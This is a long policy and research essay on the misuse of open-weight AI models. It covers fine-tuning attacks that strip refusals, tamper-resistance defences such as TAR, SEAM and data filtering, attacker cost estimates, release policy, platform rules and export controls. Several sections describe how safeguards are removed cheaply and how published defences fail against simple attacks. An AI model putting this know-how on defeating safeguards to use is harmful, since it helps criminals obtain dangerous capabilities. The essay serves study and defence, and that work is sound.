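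How much a group gains from an altered model therefore depends on what it wants. In the July tests, the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about security precautions, planning and autonomous operations. An extremist group can often get help hiding its communications without an altered model, but has more use for one if it wants help with a bomb. The two altered models in the sample complied with 89% and 100% of requests. In the October edition, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety in its original form and about 3 after alteration. The benchmark measures only whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it.

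Scholars who doubt the threat add that terrorists have historically chosen technology that is cheap, accessible and simple. They expect AI to make terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they can do. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts nearly all of this reasoning but uses it to argue that an uncensored model on private hardware should suit terrorists very well, because it is cheap, easy to adapt and hard to detect, and no provider can withdraw it. The argument is convincing about privacy but less so about simplicity. A web chatbot works on any phone with a connection, while a capable local model needs a suitable computer and someone who can set it up. Many groups will accept some risk of exposure to avoid that, though this may change once a few of them go to prison because of their chat logs.

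None of the evidence shows what these groups would do if closed models became much harder to misuse. As long as they prefer ChatGPT or Claude, better safeguards at the frontier labs can hinder them. If they respond by switching to downloaded models, the labs will see less misuse partly because some of it has moved elsewhere.

### A forecast of the first major attack

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it. The paper makes nine predictions about the first major terrorist attack in which AI helps with a cyber, biological or chemical weapon. The predictions are meant to be specific enough to prove wrong. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths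 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette why he expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He said the layers of protection around a closed model work well together when the developer applies all of them. He did not predict in the interview what type of group would carry out the attack. The paper is about terrorism, so a ransomware gang that did a billion dollars' worth of damage for money would presumably not count, although it might be the more likely culprit.

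The prediction about the model covers every kind except a closed one with good safeguards, so it is less bold than it sounds. After an attack with a closed model, people would also be inclined to call its safeguards poor because they had failed, so a fair test would require grading each closed model's safeguards before the attack. The prediction also doesn't specify whether the model would be open-weight or closed, which is what a funder would most like to know.

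Casper was bolder about timing, telling the Harvard Gazette that open-weight models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open-weight model might match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He expects temporary disruption in cybersecurity to follow. He was less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there has been less open research on them and no major incident so far.

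## Can open weights be made to resist tampering?

A developer can't supervise a model after publishing it, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Ordinary safety training is easy to remove because it mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Some researchers have tried training the finished model so that its safeguards are harder to undo. Others keep dangerous material out of pre-training so the model never learns it. This second approach has worked far better in tests, but only for some subjects. A well-organised group could pay for the computing time to attack either defence.

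### Training against a simulated attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer starts with a model that already has some safeguard, such as one that no longer answers questions about biological weapons correctly. In each round of training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how badly the safeguard has failed, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that minimise

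$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is a penalty that grows as the attacked model regains its harmful knowledge, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that penalty over different attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities, and the two $\lambda$'s set how much each penalty counts. Without $L_{\text{retain}}$, the developer could score perfectly by filling the weights with random numbers, which would make the model useless.

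Tamirisa and colleagues first tried an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that made the attacker's errors as large as possible, but the errors rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded. An $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewarded uncertainty, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next words, worked better.

They tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. The last column shows how the defence changed the model's scores on other subjects.

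| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack (average) | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In biology, the same attacks brought the scores of models with four other defences back to at least 61%, so TAR was a large improvement. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. For the biology version, the drop was 30% of the model's original margin above guessing, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much.

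TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary safety training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection varied against attacks they had not simulated, but they thought later work could easily fix this.

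### A model that breaks when someone tampers with it

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) take a different approach in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. They accept that an attacker will be able to fine-tune the model, and their method, SEAM, is meant to ensure that doing so ruins it.

The method relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, which shows how the model's error on some set of examples would change if each weight changed slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, which reduces the error. If $g_a$ is the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless ones, SEAM minimises

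$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta \, \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\| \, \|g_b\|}$$

The last term is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful examples, the error on harmless tasks changes by roughly $-\eta \, (g_a \cdot g_b)$. When the gradients point in opposite directions, this number is positive, so the model gets worse at harmless tasks as it gets better at causing harm. $L_{\text{ul}}$ pushes the model away from harmful answers in advance, which forces the attacker to take more of these damaging steps. $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests normally. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

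SEAM reduced the average general ability score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on kinds of harm they had left out when building the defence. Each cell below gives the harmfulness score, then the general ability score.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Model with SEAM |
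|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. By that standard the weakest attack narrowly succeeded, although its harmfulness score of 11.7% is still far below the ordinary model's. The stronger attacks produced models that were harmless or barely worked.

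Wang and colleagues also report that a ruined model is extremely hard to repair, but an attacker can start again from the original file, having lost only the cost of one training run. SEAM therefore has to withstand every attempt, including those by people who have studied how it works. The researchers tried several such attacks, but they leave to future research the ones that aim to make the model harmful while preserving its abilities. They also did not test very large models.

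### What outside testers found

Casper and colleagues reviewed this research in March 2026. Papers that introduce a defence often claim it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually uses several examples. At ten per step, 300 steps would cover 3,000 examples. But outside testers have also broken defences that were supposed to last much longer, and those that held tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

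In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the limit lower, at a few dozen steps or "maybe a couple hundred at best". Either way, a few hundred steps would not delay anyone for long. Two outside teams found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and left models writing badly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, Carnegie Mellon University, May 2026) found that TAR and SEAM both failed against simpler attacks than those they were built to resist.

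Defences predictably do worse when other people test them, because their designers can test only against attacks they have thought of, whereas an attacker can choose a method after seeing the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks when they found ones that broke early versions of TAR, but they could not try everything. Casper and colleagues note that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of attacks. No benchmark yet covers the full range of ways to alter a model, so a defence that passes every existing test might still fail against another attack.

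### Leaving dangerous material out

Fine-tuning an ordinary model mostly uncovers knowledge it already has, but if the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with most of the material on dangerous biology removed.

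The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for technical terms from a list. About 92% of documents contained too few to raise concern and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small AI model classified each remaining document by whether it was about a dangerous subject. Filtering used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model and took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. Those 2,880 chip-hours would cost about $8,600 at $3 an hour. A stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word list caught, including many harmless ones.

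O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this at least ten times as well as models with the best defences added after pre-training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Training on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' dangerous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that trains a finished model to garble its internal processing of harmful text.

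Filtering training data has produced the best result so far, but only in small models that were not competitive even with others of their size. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 550 billion tokens, while frontier models are trained on trillions. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a stronger attack might have recovered more of it. Casper called the work a proof of concept in his talk. He and O'Brien also praised filtering in the 2026 review they led, so that review is not independent confirmation.

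### Why filtering did not help gpt-oss

With gpt-oss, however, Wallace and colleagues saw no visible benefit from roughly halving several biology datasets. Casper and colleagues take this to mean that filtering can work but may depend on how developers do it. They cannot make a precise comparison because developers seldom publish how much data they removed. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the effect.

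The most likely explanation is that OpenAI left too much of the material in the training data. If a fact appears in a hundred documents and a developer removes half of them at random, about fifty remain, which might be enough for a large model to learn it. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models need more extensive filtering, which matters because the largest models most need a defence. Web search may also have hidden some of the effect of filtering, since a model that can look up a fact does not need to have learned it.

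Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. A model can't guess the details of a laboratory method that was absent from its training data. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably stopped models from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, because neither requires special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole areas of science but not for narrower topics. One possible reason is that a model can infer the missing information from closely related material.

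Dangerous biology is fairly easy to separate from what most customers want, although a vaccine researcher might miss some of it. Cybersecurity knowledge is much harder to separate. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand how somebody could exploit it, and the same document often explains both. Much of hacking skill is also programming skill, which developers want their models to have. A model can also make up for some missing documents by learning from its own successful attacks. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for cybersecurity as an open question. TAR's cybersecurity result doesn't settle it, because the result comes from a multiple-choice test, which can't show whether a model can break into a network.

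Filtering is of limited use against most criminal gangs, because fraud requires persuasive writing, which no developer will filter out, and extortion requires the skills that are hardest to separate from ordinary programming. Filtering is more useful against the rarer group that wants a biological weapon.

### A model can read what it never learned

A model that has no training on a subject can still answer questions about it if someone supplies the right document. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, which a non-expert would find hard without the summary but trivial with it. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the summaries.

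Circuit breaking helped here by stopping models from using the summaries. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and gave them the summaries. Casper and colleagues know of no defence against this that survives tampering.

It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who has found the right paper could read it without a model. The questions also tested whether a model could pick out a fact from a short text, which is very different from planning months of laboratory work from dozens of papers that partly contradict each other. Human experts search the web better than beginners because they know what to look for, and a model without background knowledge may have the same handicap as a beginner. Casper and colleagues say that nobody had tested this directly in large models. It is reasonable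 to think that filtering makes biological misuse harder even when the attacker has documents, but nobody can say by how much without such a test.

### Defences from late 2026

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) aims to prevent a released model from later learning a chosen ability, while keeping it useful for everything else. Most earlier work tried to preserve refusals or general safety. A defence that blocked learning itself would work against an attacker who supplies the missing knowledge, which filtering alone does not.

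*Fool's Gold* (August 2026) proposes deceiving people who remove a model's safeguards. This might work well against groups that have no expert to check the model's answers, but it has been difficult to achieve. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about dangerous biology to the training data and found no clear benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

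Both defences came out after the Carnegie Mellon paper, and no independent test of either seems to have appeared yet. Given what happened to TAR and SEAM, outsiders should try to break these newer defences before anyone relies on them.

A third recent method shows how much easier the problem is for a company that keeps control of its model. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way for a fine-tuning service to repair a customer's model after training. The service then sends suspicious requests to the repaired version and ordinary ones to the version the customer trained. The developers report that in their main test this reduced harmful answers from an average of 11.5% to 0.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. A frontier lab that offers fine-tuning could use something similar, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home would leave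 out the repair.

### What a defence costs an attacker

The number of training steps a defence can withstand is a poor measure of the trouble it causes. The attacker's cost is roughly

$$C = n \times h \times p + D$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $h$ is the chip-hours each step takes, $p$ is the price of a chip-hour, and $D$ is the cost of the training data and the people who prepare it. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is about $100 for 10,000 steps, so a defence that holds out for another 1,000 steps adds about $10 to the bill. Casper and colleagues give an even lower estimate. They say that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

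O'Brien and colleagues' $100 worth of training did not restore the missing knowledge, so a real attacker would pay more, though nobody knows how much more. The attacker might also have to try many settings. Forty attempts would cost about $4,000, or about $40,000 on a model that uses ten times as many weights for each token. One skilled person with $10,000 could afford the attempts only on the smaller model, while a successful extortion gang could afford them on either.

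Data may cost more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues trained on a collection of 24,453 documents that, together with its accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help. The documents are also fairly harmless, and truly dangerous ones would be harder to get. But an attacker wouldn't need to produce the tests, and nobody has measured how good the data have to be. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether data would be much of an obstacle.

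An attacker who defeats a defence can also share the altered model, which spreads the cost over many users. If the attacker spends $50,000 and 3,700 people download the model, that is less than $14 each. This is a serious problem for defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, given how many uncensored variants hobbyists already share. It is probably less serious for filtering the training data, because a hobbyist who wants an unrestricted chatbot has little reason to spend months teaching it how to make a biological weapon.

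Finally, an attacker can avoid one developer's strong defence by switching to an equally capable model released without one. Developers have also shown little interest in measuring the problem. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence in 2025 that leading developers of open-weight models ran rigorous safety tests, and noted that Meta generally published no figures for dangerous abilities when it evaluated Llama.

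### Does a modest obstacle help?

Supporters of these defences can reply that they don't have to stop everyone to be useful. Most door locks can be picked, but they still keep out the many burglars who can't pick them or won't bother. If a defence kept out beginners and poorly organised groups, police and intelligence services could concentrate on the rest.

The argument holds only if the obstacle separates more capable attackers from less capable ones. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that requiring extra training steps does this. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and knowledge to run several thousand, so a model that withstands a few hundred more only makes them wait longer. Requiring specialist data is more promising, because a fraud gang or a lone extremist with a gaming computer may not have it. In biology, a filtered model is therefore probably a real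 obstacle to such people.

None of the tests described here has measured whether these defences stop teams without a specialist, because experts in machine learning carried out all the attacks. To find out, researchers could recruit teams with different levels of skill, give each a fixed budget, and ask them to restore a harmless ability that a developer had removed. Some teams would get a model with the defence and others the same model without it. If teams without a specialist usually failed with the defended model but succeeded with the other, the defence would be doing what its supporters claim. If it only delayed them by an afternoon, it would fall short of that claim.

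The public record after a model's release could also provide evidence of whether its defence works. Uncensored copies of new models now usually appear within days. If a popular model with a new defence went six months without a working uncensored copy, that would suggest the defence had stopped many skilled and motivated people. Researchers would have to test any copies that did appear, and check whether people had tried to break the defence or had just downloaded another model.

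## What can release policy and law do?

Defences built into the weights help only if developers use them, and few do. Governments could require developers to do more, and could also regulate the sites that host models, the companies that rent out computing power, and the people who alter or use models. A mid-tier actor with its own hardware can avoid most of these rules. Rules that apply before release are the most promising, but they would have to constrain developers in China as well as in the United States.

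### Developers, before release

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model gradually. It might start with a few outside testers, then offer the model through its own servers, and publish the weights last. Until that last step, the developer can watch what people do, add safeguards or cancel the release. Casper and colleagues discuss a fine-tuning service as one possible stage, with few limits on what people upload, so that the developer can learn what they will do once they have the weights.

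Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the model's potential for harmful as well as legitimate use, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its servers, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai wrote the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, so this account comes partly from the developer.

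Staged release gives defenders some warning, but attackers eventually get the same model. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It cites an unnamed American lab's finding that Z.ai's newest model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because it considered the model too dangerous.

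A government could also require developers to test their models under malicious fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues call such a test a necessary step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement by researchers, also holds that nobody can assess the worst case without one. But few developers report doing it. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 models from ten developers, and only OpenAI reported tampering tests. Six developers mentioned, at least briefly, choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned staged release. Developers may take safety measures that they don't document.

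Other developers may have published such tests since then, but there is little sign of it. Tse and colleagues, writing 15 months after the release of gpt-oss, still use OpenAI's study as their example and name no other developer that has published one. They give no results for GLM-5.3 either.

A test is only useful if a bad result can stop the release. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model, because the risk is acceptable even if somebody strips its safeguards or fine-tunes it for harm. The developer should restrict a yellow model, for instance by giving access only to vetted researchers or by keeping the model on its own servers while deciding what to do, and should suspend the release of a red one. They argue that the limits should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, since a developer can't add account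 checks or filters once the weights are public. The limits also depend on how well society could cope with misuse, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable after defences improve.

This is a sensible way to think about a release, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the company that wants to publish. Zhang argues that existing evaluations do not give a developer enough confidence to justify holding a model back, even without pressure from competitors. If a law required only "a tampering test", a developer could spend an afternoon on one and report that it found nothing. The law would need to set a minimum budget for the simulated attack and require someone other than the developer to run or check it. It would also have to protect outside testers. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open-weight models put legal or technical obstacles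 in the way of researchers who test their safeguards in good faith.

Such a rule would be easier to enforce than one for millions of users, because few companies can train a leading model. It would not affect models that are already public.

### Platforms that host models

A law could require hosting sites such as Hugging Face to check what people upload, remove models made for crime, and verify the identity of anyone who downloads the riskiest ones. Tse and colleagues consider these sites, and the businesses that run the models for others, the main places left for such checks once the weights are public.

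Hugging Face has content policies, but Casper and colleagues, one of whom works there, say that sites like it can struggle to find and remove models that violate their policies. The site has more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models, but this may not be a failure of enforcement, since Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite does not consider such models necessarily harmful. A law would therefore have to specify which models it forbids. Banning every model without refusals would take away tools that security researchers use, and banning only models made for crime would require someone to distinguish them from those tools.

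Telling them apart is difficult at this scale. People may upload thousands of models a day, and an uploader avoiding attention can leave the word "uncensored" out of the title. A platform could instead try to trace which uploads descend from a dangerous model, but Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Watermarks, which are identifying signals hidden in a model or its output, often disappear when someone fine-tunes the model or rounds its weights.

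Platforms can scan models at scale when they know what to look for. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a commercial scanner that works with Hugging Face and has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models. However, it looks for flaws that could harm the person who downloads a model, such as hidden back doors, and not for models that person could use to harm someone else.

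Platform rules would mostly affect hobbyists who publish uncensored variants and people who download whatever they find first. An organised group could easily get around these rules.

### Cloud providers

Governments could require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious use. This would be a real inconvenience for a gang that has to rent a server and wants to stay anonymous. It would not affect a gang that can run the model on a gaming card, and providers of bare servers would often have little to report.

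Gomes, who opposes restricting open weights, proposes building the checks into chips. Under his starting rules, a chip would create a signed record of any training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so that nobody could copy them freely. Chips would also have to check in with an authority periodically, and would lose some functions if they did not. He accepts that chips already in use would remain outside the system for years.

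Even if every old chip were gone, these rules would not address the misuse of open-weight models. Removing a model's refusals takes too little computation to exceed any practical limit on the size of a training run. Gomes's second rule might work for a frontier model, but a model that runs only on approved machines is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues make the same point about locking models to particular hardware, which they consider useful at most for an intermediate stage of release or in a few special cases.

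### People who alter a model

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on this. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications). Tse and colleagues explain that the provider of such a model must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even if the model is openly licensed. According to Özcan and colleagues, the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to the people who will build on the model, because a developer can hardly monitor misuse after publishing it.

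Someone who modifies a model can become its provider in law and take on these duties. The change has to make a significant difference to the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. To make this easier to apply, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rule of thumb, which is that the computation used for the change should exceed a third of the computation used to train the original:

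$$C_{\text{change}} > \tfrac{1}{3} \, C_{\text{original}}$$

For a model that only just counts as posing systemic risk, the guideline's threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. An H100 chip can do at most roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ an hour. Removing the refusals from a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 cost less than $2.50 in 2024. At $3 an hour, that buys less than an hour on one chip, or at most about a millionth of the threshold.

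The gap is too large to close by adjusting the fraction. At that price, even an attacker who spent $1 million on computing could do at most $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a third of the required amount. The guideline would therefore miss both the cheap removal of refusals and much expensive malicious fine-tuning. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. The guideline has a reasonable purpose, which is to spare a hospital or small company that adapts a model from the duties of the company that trained it. Lowering the fraction to a millionth would burden thousands of such users but very few criminals.

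Regulators could judge a modification by its effect on a model's risk instead of the amount of computation it used. They might decide that anyone who publishes an uncensored copy of a model with systemic risk has changed its risk significantly and is responsible for it. This would apply to hobbyists who post under a traceable account, and might reduce the supply of uncensored models. A gang that alters a model and keeps it private would break the same rule undetected.

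American state laws also target large developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and imposes its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. Neither law imposes those duties on a hobbyist or a gang that alters a downloaded model.

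Liability may do more to prevent accidents. Gomes points out that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, businesses that deploy a modified model can be liable for the harm it causes. A company that sells an AI tutor for schools built on an open-weight model therefore has a reason to check whether fine-tuning has damaged the model's safety training. Gomes acknowledges that liability has little effect on misuse outside business.

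### End users

Developers can forbid certain uses in a licence but have trouble enforcing the terms. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited military use. Tse and colleagues note that the terms can also get lost when someone uploads a modified copy.

Criminal law already covers most of the harm. Fraud, extortion and making a biological weapon are illegal whatever software the offender uses. A separate law against having an uncensored model might let the police charge someone whose laptop they had already seized, but it would not help them find offenders, and it would criminalize many people who now use such models legally. It might deter some beginners, but a gang that already risks prison for extortion would have little reason to worry about a further charge.

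### Influence, theft and misuse in Washington

Chinese open-weight models became a political issue in the United States in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than misuse by criminals. One worry is that American companies might come to depend on Chinese models, which could contain hidden flaws or reflect Beijing's priorities. Another is theft, because American officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on answers from American ones, a practice called distillation.

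The House committees published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. It makes 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees also want to extend an order that banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and to launch a national programme to build American open-weight models.

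The same month, Reuters reported in a story carried by Hindustan Times that the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Three people told Reuters about the plan, but it was unclear how much support it had. It would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions.

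These measures may be worthwhile as a response to influence. In August, 60% of American traffic on a service that routes requests to different models went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Uren also finds the committees vague about the specific risks to those companies, and notes that DoorDash, for one, already treats the models' output as untrusted. But the measures would not stop misuse, because a gang could still run Qwen on its own computer after a company removed it from customer service.

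The committees do discuss misuse. They say someone could remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. That is far more than the few dollars researchers spent on smaller models, perhaps because Z.ai's model is much larger, but a gang could easily pay it. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

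If those reports are right, this is one of the clearest cases so far of an open-weight model being used in a serious crime. The attackers may not have tampered with the model, since unaltered ones often help with hacking. Banning DeepSeek from American government offices would not have protected the banks.

The proposed programme for American open-weight models could give criminals more models to use. An American model would be just as easy to alter after publication as a Chinese one, unless its developer had filtered the training data or added some other lasting defence. The programme would include shared facilities for evaluating models. If those facilities ran serious tampering tests and could block a release, the government would have at least some control over the models it had paid for.

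Penalties for copying American models might indirectly delay misuse. A bill drafted in April 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, would have the government identify developers that copy American models improperly and consider sanctions against them. The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with economic and military competition. But if copying helps Chinese developers catch up, as American officials believe, stopping it might also lengthen the time before dangerous abilities appear in open-weight models, where criminals could use them.

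### Where export controls can still act

The strongest American action against misuse in 2026 targeted closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 came back only for approved American institutions.

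The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. According to an article in Lawfare, the company advertised it as a model that any business could download, regardless of borders. GLM-5.2 was less capable than the models Anthropic had withdrawn, so the order still denied attackers some capability. But no government could have had GLM-5.2 switched off in the same way.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk if they apply at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because anyone can copy them. A Just Security article on open-source AI similarly calls such controls porous and recommends deciding how to release each model according to its risks. Physical goods are easier to control. Another Just Security article says that controls on advanced chip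 manufacturing equipment still impose costs and delays, but cannot contain an ability that has already spread through open weights.

Governments can also restrict access to computing power. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented them in data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department posted a rule against this practice, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. The department also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. The rule applies to cloud providers, but it targets Chinese developers and would not stop a gang from renting a server to run a finished model.

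Chip controls can therefore delay the next Chinese model or make it less capable, which gives defenders more time, though how much is uncertain. Gomes points out that DeepSeek built R1 under severe hardware restrictions. He also cites an American prosecution over at least $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips. Neither case proves that the controls had no effect, because DeepSeek might have done better without them.

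The Chinese government has more direct power over Chinese developers. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. In the meantime, companies have to register when they sell a technology abroad, license it to foreigners or come under foreign control, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk notes that what counts as exporting is less clear for a model than for a metal, so it is hard to say how the rules would treat weights that anyone can download.

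Beijing seems to want influence over other countries more than protection from criminals. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing has no plan to cut off open models now but is showing that it can. A government with that power could also require a tampering test before a model is published, though there is no sign yet that Beijing intends to.

### The dispute over restriction

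In July 2026, while American officials were discussing sanctions and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, more than 70 companies signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Lawfare lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations as signatories of what appears to be the same letter. Their case against a ban is strong because nobody can withdraw published weights and most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. An American ban would leave existing copies where they are and give Chinese developers even more of the market.

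The same two facts do not show that developers should be free to publish whatever they like. Tech Policy Press argues that the companies were right to oppose a ban but went too far, because rules should still require developers of open models to reduce foreseeable risks. Dario Amodei's doubts about the letter are strongest for models that have not been published yet. If a release can't be undone, it makes sense to check the model more carefully beforehand. But if only American companies have to check, the next dangerous model may come from another country.

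Some opponents of restriction are arguing about trade. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says that if customers prefer a cheap open model to an expensive closed one, that is ordinary competition. This is a fair answer to American labs that want protection from cheaper rivals, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

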